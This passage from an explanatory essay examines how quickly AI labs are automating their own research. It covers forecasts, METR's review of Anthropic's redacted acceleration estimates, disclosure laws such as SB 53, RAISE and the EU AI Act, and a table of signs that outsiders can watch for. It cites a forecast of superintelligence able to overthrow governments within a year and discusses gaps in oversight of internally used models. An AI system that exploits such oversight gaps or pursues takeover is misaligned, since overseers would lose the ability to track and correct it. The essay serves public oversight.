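- Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year.
- Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

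Christiano's forecast is compatible with the 2018 argument that partial systems come first. They can come first and still leave only a year.

Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree over whether AI's contribution to AI research will make AI better at that research. OpenAI's next figures could help settle this. If the feedback is strong, agents should reach 80% on the shorter tasks well before August 2027, but if computing power or data limits them, they should get there later than that. Still, Patel reports that both agreed the world needs a plan, even if the chance of superhuman AI before 2029 is only the 20% or so that Erdil gives it.

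### Who sees the signs

Laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders see the collaboration phase late and may miss its end. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, but otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

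METR saw more than any other outsider. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the investigation and took no payment. Reasonable changes to the analysis put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic's redactions leave readers little information to narrow that range. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

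Even a laboratory that publishes its conclusions may state them more confidently in public than in private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and an overall factor above two described as "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

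A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. In the extrapolation from OpenAI's figures, a 16-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of the time left.

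A laboratory can also miss the signs if it waits for full automation before raising the alarm, and it then gives no warning during the collaboration phase, however long that phase lasts. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring notice of automated AI research. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so state officials may get notice that the public doesn't.

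New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An agent starting to complete most of its work unaided is not such an incident, so a company could go through the whole collaboration phase without having to file a report. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, but only from 2028, when agents will already be completing 90% of half-day tasks if the extrapolation holds.

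The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary code of practice under the Act lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. However, the Act's preamble excludes some models that a company uses only for internal processes, so it is unclear how far these duties cover a research agent that its developer uses only internally.

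These laws mainly cover risks and incidents, and a company can comply with them without publishing how much of its research AI does alone. In its September report, OpenAI called for a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It repeated the proposal in November. OpenAI also promised to keep publishing such information without a requirement, but it gave no date for its next update.

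Others want to pressure Anthropic in particular. Naam wants Anthropic and other companies to match the detail of OpenAI's figures in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Investors may also get some information, since Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

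Anthropic's concern about helping rivals is reasonable for details of training methods, but much weaker for summary statistics. A company could publish the share of tasks its agents complete unaided, or how often a person changes an agent's plan, without revealing how it trained the agents. These statistics would be more useful if every company used the same definitions and an auditor checked a sample of sessions.

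### Signs to watch for

Five of the eight researchers Owen interviewed would rather measure how much AI tools raise researchers' productivity than test autonomous agents. Owen concluded that tests of agents might be most useful for detecting rapid and substantial automation. Both are worth doing, because measuring productivity shows how much AI is helping researchers, and testing agents can show when AI is about to do the research autonomously.

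What a fall in human interventions means depends on why the collaboration phase exists. If training an autonomous agent requires records of collaboration, the fall may mean that training on those records is working. If an autonomous agent can be trained another way, a laboratory could replace a heavily supervised agent with it, and interventions might not fall beforehand.

| Sign | If collaboration must come first | If developers can skip it | If it is common but not required | Can outsiders see it? |
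|---|---|---|---|---|
| People intervene less often | Models may be learning from earlier corrections, so autonomy is getting closer | A weak sign, because an agent trained another way could arrive while interventions are still frequent | AI is taking over more tasks, and the phase is probably nearing its end | Only if companies publish the figures, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have begun to |
| Agents choose experiments as well as researchers do | Models have probably learned judgement from working with people | Models have learned judgement from papers, past results or trial and error | AI can do one of the last essential tasks | Partly. Outsiders can test released models but not internal ones |
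| Results are no worse without human direction | The phase has done its job and is over for that kind of work | The phase is over for that kind of work, or never happened | The phase is over for that kind of work, even if people still supervise | Rarely. A company has to run the comparison and publish it, as Anthropic did for ten alignment failures |
| An agent succeeds without training on collaboration records | This refutes the claim that the records are necessary | This is what the position predicts, and autonomy could come with little notice | This is no surprise, and the phase may still last as long as AI's abilities are uneven | Almost never for the leading models, because companies disclose so little about training data. Developers of open models could show it |
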